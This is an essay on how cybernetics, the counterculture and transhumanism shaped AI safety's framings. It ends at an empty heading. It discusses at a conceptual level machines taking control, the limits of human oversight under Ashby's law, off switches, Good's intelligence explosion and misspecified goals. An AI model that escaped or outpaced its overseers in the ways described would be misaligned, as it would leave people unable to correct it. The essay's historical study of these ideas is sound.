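# How countercultural and techno-utopian traditions shaped the AI safety field's framings

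## What AI safety is and how a tradition's influence can be shown

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Historically it has centred on loss of control and catastrophe, especially the possibility that machines more capable than people will act against human interests and nobody will be able to stop them. Many of the people who shaped the field came out of cybernetics, the Californian counterculture, libertarian techno-optimism or transhumanism, or had read the literature of these older movements. Some critics hold that the movements left the field with a distorted picture of what is dangerous about AI. The field's defenders reply that an idea's origin is no evidence against it. The criticism depends on the historical claim that these movements did shape the field, so that claim needs checking first.

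Organised work on AI safety is recent. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the start of formal work to the 2000s and regard nearly everything earlier as speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and only later concentrated on the dangers of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Safety researchers now test AI models for dangerous abilities, try to understand the computations inside them, look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and draft rules for governments.

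Much of this work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can conflict. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Their definition therefore includes a system that faithfully serves a secret police force.

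AI ethics is a separate research community centred on the present harms of AI. Its members study discrimination by biased algorithms, labour, accountability, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, and the concentration of power in private hands. Whether this work counts as AI safety depends on the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three. The broadest includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A narrower one includes only, or mainly, work on catastrophes from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and tries to reduce them. This definition excludes work that uses no engineering methods, including much of the philosophy from which the field developed.

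According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, researchers often state the broad definition but work with the catastrophic one. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for example, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two philosophers find similar language in papers by prominent researchers and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Such quotations are good evidence of how the field describes itself but weaker evidence of how its members spend their time, which would be better measured by counting papers, grants or staff. That self-description still matters because it affects who counts as an expert when a minister wants advice on the dangers of AI.

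### One failure under three framings

A framing is a way of stating a problem that determines what counts as the danger, its cause and an acceptable remedy. A hypothetical case illustrates this. A city welfare office buys an AI system to identify fraudulent claims, and the vendor has trained the system to maximise the money the office recovers. Within a year, most of the people it flags are sick or elderly claimants who made small mistakes on their forms. These claimants pay what the office demands and rarely appeal.

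A safety researcher might say that the system had the wrong goal. The office wanted to find fraud, but the system optimized for recovered money, which correlated with fraud in the training data but stopped doing so in use. On this account, the remedy is technical: a better objective, tests before release, and perhaps a person who reviews the flags.

A lawyer for the claimants would more likely call the vendor negligent, because it could have found out in an afternoon whom the system was flagging but sold it without checking. On that view, the remedy is liability, with damages large enough to make the next vendor check.

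A welfare-rights organiser may see the welfare office as an unjust institution that treats poor people as suspects and demands repayment before it hears them, as it did long before it bought any software. The organiser wants a right to contest decisions, different people in charge, or no fraud-hunting programme at all. More accurate software might even make things worse by making the programme cheaper to run.

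These descriptions can all be true, but they still compete, because a fix that satisfies the safety researcher may not address the organiser's complaint, and a legislature that hears only about wrong goals will pay for research on goals. Part of the organiser's case also falls outside the broad definition of AI safety, the most generous on offer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

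### The traditions and the newer movements

Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. A thermostat, the stock example of feedback, measures the result of its own action and corrects the next one. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the subject in a 1948 book. Its most distinguished gathering in Britain was the Ratio Club, a dining club of mostly young brain scientists, engineers and mathematicians. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* reconstructs its history from archives and interviews. The club met regularly from 1949 to 1955, usually in the basement of a London hospital, and barred professors so that nobody would feel obliged to defer.

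The counterculture was a set of American movements of the 1960s and 1970s that sought change through consciousness, community and tools. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, which began in 1968, recommended books and equipment to people who meant to remake their lives without waiting for government help. Some of those people in California came to see the computer as another of these tools.

Libertarian techno-optimism is the belief that individuals and markets will use technology to solve most human problems if governments leave them alone. It flourished around Silicon Valley in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Its most futuristic adherents were the Extropians, transhumanists who gathered around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988 and later around its mailing list.

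Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, but the organised movement began decades later with the Extropians, followed by the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998. As the Extropians show, one person could belong to more than one tradition, so it is sometimes impossible to say which one an idea came from.

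Some newer movements grew up with AI safety and partly overlap with it. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The community is devoted to better reasoning and is very concerned with AI risk. Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists also hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, as a single bundle, which they call TESCREAL.

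### Four tests of influence

The claim that transhumanism "influenced" AI safety could mean many things. Carvalho, in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, complains that the word is practical but ambiguous and does not capture the complexity of how ideas develop. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, described a mistake that it invites, in which a historian notices that an argument in one book resembles an argument in an older book and concludes that the later author had the earlier one in mind. A related mistake is to credit earlier writers with doctrines they could not have held. Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer, distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars argued over whether he had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, although the historical debate behind that doctrine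 began some two centuries after his death.

Histories of AI risk can make the same mistake. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early arguments about AI and catastrophe in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted on LessWrong under the username lukeprog (2012). One entry is a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which robots ordered to protect people from harm interfere with every part of their lives and lobotomise those who resist. Muehlhauser classes this as "perverse instantiation", a term from a book that Bostrom had not yet published. The story does fit the term, but that alone is not evidence that anyone in AI safety got the idea from Williamson.

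Four tests help to tell influence from resemblance. The test of contact is whether the people met or read each other's work. Letters, membership lists and archives can settle this, but often they survive only in part. The Extropians' mailing list opened in 1991, and lukeprog credits it with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. But subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians mostly can't read what was written in the years when some of those ideas may have first appeared.

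A field that borrows from a tradition repeats some of its terms or arguments. The more peculiar the term or argument, the better the evidence of borrowing. Anyone might think that machines could be dangerous, but two groups that use the same coined word or the same odd worked example very likely got it from a common source.

An idea passes the test of persistence if it still guides work. A founder's youthful enthusiasm is only a biographical detail if no research programme, grant or policy now depends on it.

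The hardest test to meet is the test of difference, which is whether the framing would probably have been otherwise without the tradition. Skinner wanted proof that the later writer knew the earlier one's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere and could not have reached it alone, though he admitted that hardly anyone could satisfy the last condition. Almost no claim about the ancestry of AI safety would meet that standard, which is why the test includes the word "probably". *Uncertainty and the history of ideas* (Blau, 2011) offers more usable advice, recommending that historians gather evidence from different kinds of source, weigh the competing explanations instead of looking for whatever fits the one they favour, and report how certain they are.

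An idea can do well on contact, borrowing and persistence but still fail on difference, if someone else would soon have introduced it without the tradition. The test of difference therefore depends on how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. When a LessWrong reader doubted that the timeline had been worth compiling, lukeprog answered that such history helps to predict how often this happens. Two early writers give some idea of the frequency.

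### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, since people keep and improve the machines that serve them. People also keep adding to machines' power to regulate themselves, which he thought would in time be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He concluded that people are making their own successors. He expected these successors to be kind, because they would need people to feed and repair them and help them reproduce, and thought that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He still ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and wrote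 that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would only prove that human servitude had begun.

Alan Turing took up the theme in two 1951 BBC broadcasts, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) examines. In one, he said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if the machines were kept subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In the other broadcast, he argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip human powers, and at some stage people would have to expect them to take control.

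Butler wrote some eighty years before cybernetics, the earliest of the four traditions, so his ideas were independent of them. Turing's independence is less certain. He joined the Ratio Club after its first meeting, according to the Archives Hub record of its founder's papers, and another member was I. J. Good, a wartime colleague who later wrote about machines that design better machines. Husbands and Holland report that the club was also meant for people who had had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared, so Turing's invitation suggests that he was already thinking along cybernetic lines. But Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's lectures and papers every year from 1947, before either the book or the club.

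Turing did name Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), part of which is an expanded version of the newspaper letter. He cited it in a broadcast when he spoke of machines taking control. He also listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and his mother remembered that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens. Few claims of contact and borrowing in the history of AI have better support. Because of this evidence, Butler and Turing count as one line of thought rather than two separate discoveries. That line began outside all four traditions, and cybernetics influenced it only near its end, if at all.

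It is unclear how seriously Butler and Turing meant what they said. Butler's letter includes a mock-solemn footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called Turing's 1951 predictions "comic-strip stuff", while Diane Proudfoot, another Turing scholar, reads them as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Gonçalves argues that Turing was satirising intellectuals who feared for their standing, but still believed such machines were possible. That reading seems the best of the three, because Turing had already made the same points in a 1948 technical report and a 1950 philosophy journal, where he would have been unlikely to keep repeating a mere joke. Their intent hardly matters for the test of difference, because serious people can take up an argument that a satirist has published, as Turing's own case suggests.

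The worry that machines may overtake people and take charge of them therefore fails the test of difference for the counterculture, libertarian techno-optimism and transhumanism. It very probably fails for cybernetics too, though Turing's connections leave some doubt. But this early worry lacks most of what later became distinctive of AI safety. Neither Butler in his letter nor Turing in his broadcasts treats the machine's goal as something a designer has to get right. Butler's remedy is to smash the machines, and Turing offers none. Neither proposes that a few well-meaning people build the machine first and make it benevolent. They also expected a different scale of loss from later AI safety writers. Turing expected humiliation, and Butler a comfortable domestication. Butler's entry in lukeprog's timeline reads "Machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity", and its extract from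 the letter omits his expectation that the machines would be kind masters. Permanent domestication might still count as a drastic loss of humanity's potential, but Butler objected to servitude and did not discuss the value of the future people might otherwise have had. If the four traditions shaped AI safety, the evidence should be in these later additions.

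## Cybernetics and machines that pursue the wrong purpose

Butler and Turing said little about what a machine would be trying to do. Cyberneticians could hardly avoid the question, because they studied goal-seeking, and even a thermostat can be given the wrong goal.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the air is colder than that and off when it is warm enough. This feedback loop responds the same way whether the cold comes from an open window or a frosty night. Saying the thermostat has a goal means only that it acts to close the gap between a measurement and a setting. If the householder mounts it above a radiator, it will keep the air around it at 20 degrees while people across the room are cold. The thermostat still works, but it regulates the temperature at its sensor, which the householder mistook for the temperature of the room.

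The mistake does little harm because people provide a second feedback loop when they feel cold and adjust the thermostat. Wiener feared machines for which this second loop would be too slow. He had come to feedback through wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*.

### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and that people can therefore always interrupt it or change its policy. Its counterexample is a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. The program chose moves by adding up weighted scores for such things as pieces won and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing to work out, from the record of past games, which weights best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play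 it could beat its programmer, who had written the learning procedure but did not know what strategy it would produce.

Wiener then argued that a machine no cleverer than people can still work so fast that it finishes a task before they understand how it is doing it. Criticism is useless by then, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may brake only after hitting the wall.

Being able to stop the machine does not solve this, because people also have to know when to stop it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in a similar position. Regulators still face this problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that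 a regulation can guarantee that the person in charge can intervene, but not that they can still tell whether they should.

The last step concerns the machine's purpose, which Wiener illustrated with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In it, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and Wiener expected machines to follow instructions the same way. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsalable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that launches nuclear weapons cannot learn from real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. The city welfare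 office made the same mistake as the factory owner when it used software that maximised recovered money.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they need to check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People can therefore either state the purpose correctly or keep the power to interfere, which limits the damage from a badly stated purpose. Wiener also emphasized speed, but his bottle maker example doesn't support that emphasis. The bottle maker had six months to look in his warehouse and didn't, so a slower machine might have ruined him too.

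### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

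Even if all of this is true, the bottle factory still bankrupts its owner. The owner supplied its purpose, and what Samuel called its subsidiary intentions (order more glass, run through the night) follow from that purpose by rules that his programmer wrote. Samuel explained where a machine's aims come from, but that doesn't answer Wiener's question of whether anyone could foresee where they would lead. Samuel's own program illustrates the difference, since it could beat him even though he had put in everything it had. AI safety researchers later worried a great deal about these subsidiary intentions, which they called "instrumental goals."

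Samuel does better against another argument in Wiener's paper, which compares machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Wiener supposed that many a clever Greek slave had really run his Roman master's affairs. This argument assumes that the slave has wishes of his own, as the Greek did before he was enslaved. A checkers program has none, and neither man settled whether training could produce something like them. The two arguments are easy to confuse. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) takes Wiener to mean that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. That is a fair reading of the slave passage, but not of the bottle factory example, where the danger doesn't depend on the machine rebelling.

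Samuel did not change his mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man. In draft comments on Wiener's calmer 1952 paper, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and of people who blamed the computer for human failings. Samuel admitted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because Wiener thought computers would always be far less complex than brains, and that the gap had since narrowed, but he still held to the paper's reassuring conclusion.

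### Ashby's law and human oversight

Wiener had argued that overseers may lack information, but he had not said how much they need. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and member of the Ratio Club, had already provided a way to measure it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated regulation as a game in which a disturbance arrives, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each combination. He called the number of distinct possibilities "variety". Ashby assumed that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so if a regulator never varies its response, the outcomes have as much variety as the disturbances.

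Suppose a regulator faces 12 disturbances and has 3 responses. Ashby assumed that each response produces a given outcome at most once, so at most 3 disturbances can end in that outcome. The 12 disturbances therefore produce at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least nine disturbances end badly, however cleverly the regulator chooses. It would need 12 responses to bring them all to the same result. The law of requisite variety states this in logarithms: the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses, here log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a mathematical fact about tables of disturbances, responses and outcomes, so no new invention can overturn it.

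Some writers on AI risk infer that people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, because it can do more things than they have responses for. One of Ashby's exercises shows why this inference is appealing. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he would need for complete regulation.

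Generals have nevertheless beaten armies that they could not follow in such detail, partly because many enemy manoeuvres make no difference to the result. Ashby allowed for this. If k different disturbances can lead to each outcome under the same response, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 12 ÷ (3k), which is two when k is 2 and one when k is 4. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering. An off switch is an extreme case because it stops the machine whatever the machine was doing. That single response covers all twelve disturbances, provided that the switch works, the harm is not already done and the overseer can do without the machine.

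A larger weakness in the inference is that the overseer may not have to respond to every disturbance. Ashby also considered a controller who only sets the target and leaves a regulator to deal with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome. A person who sets a thermostat, for example, doesn't need to respond to each draught. A very capable machine could likewise increase its overseer's control if it takes its targets from the overseer, so the inference depends on Wiener's question about the purpose. One of Ashby's own examples shows how the law can mislead. Hitler set targets and a state full of officials did the regulating, yet Ashby calculated that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to only one man-power. Ashby left it to the future to test whether this was true.

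Ashby's law does constrain anyone who has to catch errors one at a time. Ashby reasoned that a regulator's performance is limited by its capacity as a channel of communication, and a person who approves each action of a fast AI system has little such capacity. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that policy writers confuse oversight with control, which has to happen in advance or in real time. Ashby's limit applies most directly to approving actions one by one, which is an attempt at real-time control.

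### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, the statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, added the possibility that machines would improve themselves. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. He also thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, which was a bad one. The argument itself is short:

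1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
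5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The second premise is hard to dispute. The third is plausible, because if people managed to build the machine, a better designer should be able to go further. The argument depends most on the fourth, which requires that the gains do not shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 50 per cent, the next by 25, the next by 12.5 and so on. The machine would keep improving but never reach two and a half times its original level, so there would be no explosion. Good's premises do not specify the rate of improvement, so finding out whether an explosion is under way today requires measurement.

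The condition in the last step is nearly circular, because a machine's advice on how to control it is worth having only if the machine is already docile. The docility therefore has to come from somewhere else. Good had been more direct in a 1959 lecture, where he acknowledged that the explosion might exterminate humanity and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. lukeprog lists the lecture as an early statement of the need for human-friendly goals. Combined with Wiener's argument, it yields much of what AI safety later took as its central problem, which is that a machine's purpose has to be right at the start because the machine will soon be beyond correction.

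Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

### What later writers took up

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" became the usual way to state the danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, introduces Good in its first sentence and gives the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) credits Good as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of the scenario and quotes him, including his condition that the machine be docile (excerpt on Bookmate). The Oxford Martin School (2014) announced the book by asking whether people can prepare in advance so that an intelligence explosion is survivable.

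Others have quoted Good more loosely. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* ends the famous sentence just before its condition, which makes a conditional promise unconditional. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says Good wrote his paper for *New Scientist*, but it appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a much less popular publication. Such slips suggest that people often cite Good second-hand.

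Wiener's best-known advocate in the field is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and identifies that purpose with the fixed objective that AI researchers usually give their systems. He proposes instead that a machine start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour, which would give it a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. The proposal therefore addresses both of Wiener's concerns, the purpose a machine is given and people's ability to interfere with its operation.

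### Workers and organisations

Eleven years before the *Science* paper, a large industrial corporation asked Wiener for advice on automatic control, and he refused. Wiener's letter to United Auto Workers (UAW) President Walter Reuther (August 1949) describes the machine he would have recommended, a cheap, fast computer that takes readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, moves shafts, and checks their positions by feedback. He wrote that it would lead to factories without employees, including car assembly lines. He guessed that a critical situation would come in ten to twenty years, or in two if a war forced industry to replace workers lost to the military.

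Wiener told Reuther that the union could either get ahead of the corporations, take part in making the machines and secure the profits for labour, or try to suppress the ideas completely. He promised to support either policy without payment. If the union did nothing, he would have to look for an honest industrial group, but he admitted he knew of none he could trust that was also strong enough to keep control of the results. He saw no use in staying silent, because others would soon have the same ideas.

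The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between the two men up to 1952. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace men with machines, and later favoured job training and aid to distressed communities. These policies differ considerably from having a union build the machines itself, and it is not clear that Wiener's letter had anything to do with them. In the same year as the letter, *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an article, sent it back for rewriting and never printed it. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, an independent scholar came across the article in an archive in 2012. A BeyondTHC post quotes Wiener's warning in it of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories went on valuing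 people as they did.

His timetable was wrong. Samuel noted in 1981 that the automatic factory was still incomplete, largely because even menial factory work depends on vision, which had proved hard to reproduce. But the worry in the letter to Reuther differs from the one about the bottle factory. The bottle maker loses because his machine does something he doesn't want, whereas the car workers lose even though the machines do exactly what their owners want. A perfect solution to the problem of the wrong purpose would therefore help the bottle maker but not the car workers.

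Wiener also applied the word "machine" to organisations. When an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, he wrote in 1954, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". In the same book he argued that automatic machinery was far too crude to take control of humanity, and that the real danger was that some people would use it to increase their control over the rest. Adamson quotes these passages in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* and criticises a Marxist economist for attributing to Wiener the view that machines will one day decide independently of human judgment. By 1960, though, Wiener was warning that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer. The checkers program may have changed his mind. Wiener's admirers on the left tend to quote what he wrote in 1954, while AI safety writers tend to quote his 1960 warning.

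Some AI safety writing does address work. Russell's book discusses automation and jobs at some length, but in a chapter on the misuses of AI, separate from the problem of control. Wiener treated jobs and control together because in both cases he was asking whose purposes an automatic system serves. Later cyberneticians, including Gregory Bateson and Stafford Beer, continued to take an interest in organisations, mostly outside AI safety.

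### The four tests applied

The founders of the field's early institutions cite Good by name, so they clearly knew his work. The evidence for Wiener is more mixed. Russell had plainly read him by 2019, but the field was almost two decades old by then. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, suggests that others discovered him late. It describes being "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's paper and what the forum had been saying about AI risk, which would be an odd reaction in a community that knew it had got the idea from him. Wang traces existential-risk thinking back to early cybernetics, but the quotations from Wiener show that the ideas are similar, not that the field got them from him. Ashby's law appears in forum arguments about the limits of control, but there is little sign that the field's founders relied on it.

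The evidence that the field borrowed from Good is also strong, because it adopted "intelligence explosion", a term he coined. The genies and the sorcerer's apprentice in Wiener's paper are weaker evidence of borrowing, because everybody knows those stories. Researchers still try to specify what a system should pursue and ask what happens once AI systems design their successors.

Wiener does less well on the test of difference. People told stories about wishes granted too literally long before anyone built a computer, and engineers who give machines targets will sooner or later see one meet its target in a way they didn't intend. Someone in AI would very probably have raised the problem without him. Good's contribution is harder to replace. Others could have noticed that designing machines takes intelligence, but his version gave the Singularity Institute its statement of purpose and *Superintelligence*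 its central scenario. Without it, the field might have worried less about a single decisive event. It is uncertain how much of that credit belongs to cybernetics. Good was a member of the Ratio Club and built his 1965 paper on a theory of the brain, but he was also a statistician and a codebreaker who had talked with Turing. Wiener had written about both the bottle factory and the car workers, so cybernetics does not explain why the field took up the first and left the second to others.

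## Counterculture, space colonies and nanotechnology

Wiener had offered his help to a trade union, but by the late 1960s many of his American readers wanted nothing to do with factories, whoever ran them, and were leaving for communes. Stewart Brand, a Stanford graduate and former army photographer, thought they should take Wiener's ideas with them. He listed *Cybernetics* in his *Whole Earth Catalog* alongside geodesic domes, fringed deerskin jackets and Hewlett-Packard's latest calculators.

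### Brand's network

The media historian Fred Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, calls the people who left for the communes New Communalists, to distinguish them from the New Left. The New Left marched against the Vietnam War, formed organisations such as Students for a Democratic Society and put pressure on institutions. The New Communalists had given up on politics. They thought tools and a shared consciousness would let them live well together without it, and that the rest of the country would see the result and copy them. Turner's estimates of the movement's size vary. In the book, he writes that tens of thousands of young people set out to found communes between 1967 and 1970, but in Reimagining the Internet's *The Real Silicon Valley, with Fred Turner*, he says three quarters of a million people went back to the land between 1966 and 1973.

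Turner explains the appeal of an expensive desktop calculator on a farm by arguing that the communes he studied cared less about farming than about sharing a state of mind, and that Brand thought information could help them do it. Brand also had personal reasons for disliking large organisations. *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*, a chapter of Turner's book, quotes the diary Brand kept as a freshman in 1957, when he feared that a Soviet invasion would make him a gear in a machine. He resolved that if it came he would fight for "individualism and personal liberty", not for America, capitalism or even democracy.

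The Catalog's office in Menlo Park was near the laboratory where Douglas Engelbart's group was designing computers for individual use, and Brand ran a video camera at the group's famous demonstration in 1968. Turner reports that when Xerox opened a research centre in Palo Alto, the computer scientist Alan Kay took its librarian to Brand's shop and they bought a copy of every book. In 1972 Brand told readers of *Rolling Stone* that computers were coming to the people and that this was perhaps the best news since psychedelics. His circle created an online forum, the WELL, in 1985 and helped start *Wired* magazine in 1993. Student protesters in 1964 had treated the computer as an emblem of bureaucracy and war, and Turner gives Brand's network much of the credit for persuading people that computers could set them free.

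Turner (2007) argues that an informal, collaborative way of working began in military laboratories during the Second World War, and that the New Communalists adopted it and made it fashionable. An engineer at MIT or Stanford could therefore have picked up the same habits without any contact with the communes. Turner has complained that readers take him to mean that hippies created internet culture. He also thinks that the communes never got rid of politics. They had few rules, so charismatic members took charge, and nobody had a procedure for challenging them.

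### Space colonies

Most of the communes soon collapsed, and by the mid-1970s Brand saw space as another place to start again. In September 1974, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed in *Physics Today* that people build large settlements in orbit. Brand presented the plan a year later in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, the magazine that followed the Catalog, under the heading "Apocalypse Juggernaut, goodbye?" (Whole Earth Index, *CoEvolution Quarterly, Fall 1975*).

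Brand admitted that he had put in all his enthusiasm and few of his misgivings, partly to provoke environmentalists who had grown too fond of their problems. He then paid notable people $30 each for comments and invited ordinary readers to write as well. The National Space Society's *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies* preserves many of the replies. Of the 170 readers who wrote, 122 approved. Nearly all of the supporters were college students, and most wanted to go. The notable people were almost evenly divided, with slightly more against. The Harvard Crimson's *Futurism and All That* counted 76 contributors over 48 pages and described them as famous people or friends of Brand. They included Ken Kesey, the novelist who had made LSD famous in California. He complained that many of those eager to leave for space "never got into the earth".

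Wendell Berry, a poet and farmer, made the best case against the colonies. O'Neill treated the energy crisis as a shortage and proposed getting more energy from elsewhere. Berry thought the crisis came from the way people used energy, which a colony would leave unchanged. He added that the hundred billion dollars would go through the same corporations and officials who had profited from the forces behind the crisis. O'Neill's supporters often pointed out that his plans kept surviving technical review, and Berry answered that strip mining and fire-bombing would have survived it too. The organiser in the welfare office makes much the same complaint, that a technical fix can work perfectly and still serve an institution that ought to change. By April 1976 Berry was telling Brand that his promotion of the idea was becoming irresponsible, in a letter that opens the National Space Society's *The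 Debate Sharpens*.

Eric Drexler, an MIT student, wrote to Brand to argue the other side. In his letter, part of the National Space Society's *Life Spreads Before the Sun*, he told readers who worried about damage to space that it held dead rock, vacuum and radiation, but no ecosystems. Many of Brand's readers believed that small technologies were better than large ones. Drexler replied that small "may or may not be beautiful: good is beautiful", and that what was good depended on the situation. This fairly answers anyone who opposed large machines on principle, but it does not address Berry's main objection.

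Drexler and the founders of the L5 Society already had the idea of space colonies and the beginnings of an organisation when Brand gave them publicity and drew them into an argument with ecologists. According to Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), Drexler had been thinking about large-scale space activity before O'Neill's article appeared, and a physics professor sent him to O'Neill, who made him his first research assistant on space colonies. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, read O'Neill in *Physics Today* and incorporated the L5 Society in August 1975, about when Brand was preparing his issue. They named it after a point near the Moon's orbit where, according to the National Space Society, a colony could stay without burning fuel. Keith Henson proposed that the society eventually disband at a mass meeting in a space colony.

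The L5 Society also engaged in politics. Some of its leading members had come from the antiwar, environmental and women's movements, and in 1979 it campaigned successfully against American acceptance of a United Nations treaty on the Moon. Turner's distinction between the New Left and the New Communalists is useful, but the society does not fit neatly into either group.

Timothy Leary, the psychologist who had campaigned for LSD, joined this circle after a prison term for drug offences. He toured promoting SMI2LE, his programme of space migration, intelligence increase and life extension, and Michaud credits him with bringing in some of the society's early members. Robert Anton Wilson, a writer of futurist and science fiction books, travelled with L5 activists to the Habitat conference in Vancouver in 1976. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the Extropians, later placed both men in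 that movement's tradition, understandably, since all three of Leary's aims became Extropian ones. The society itself provided another link. In 1985, according to IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson*, Drexler persuaded Henson of the merits of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. But Leary and Wilson were enthusiasts who gave the Extropians no theory of how intelligent machines might go wrong, and the evidence connects them much more strongly to transhumanism than to AI safety.

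### Planning for a machine that nobody had built

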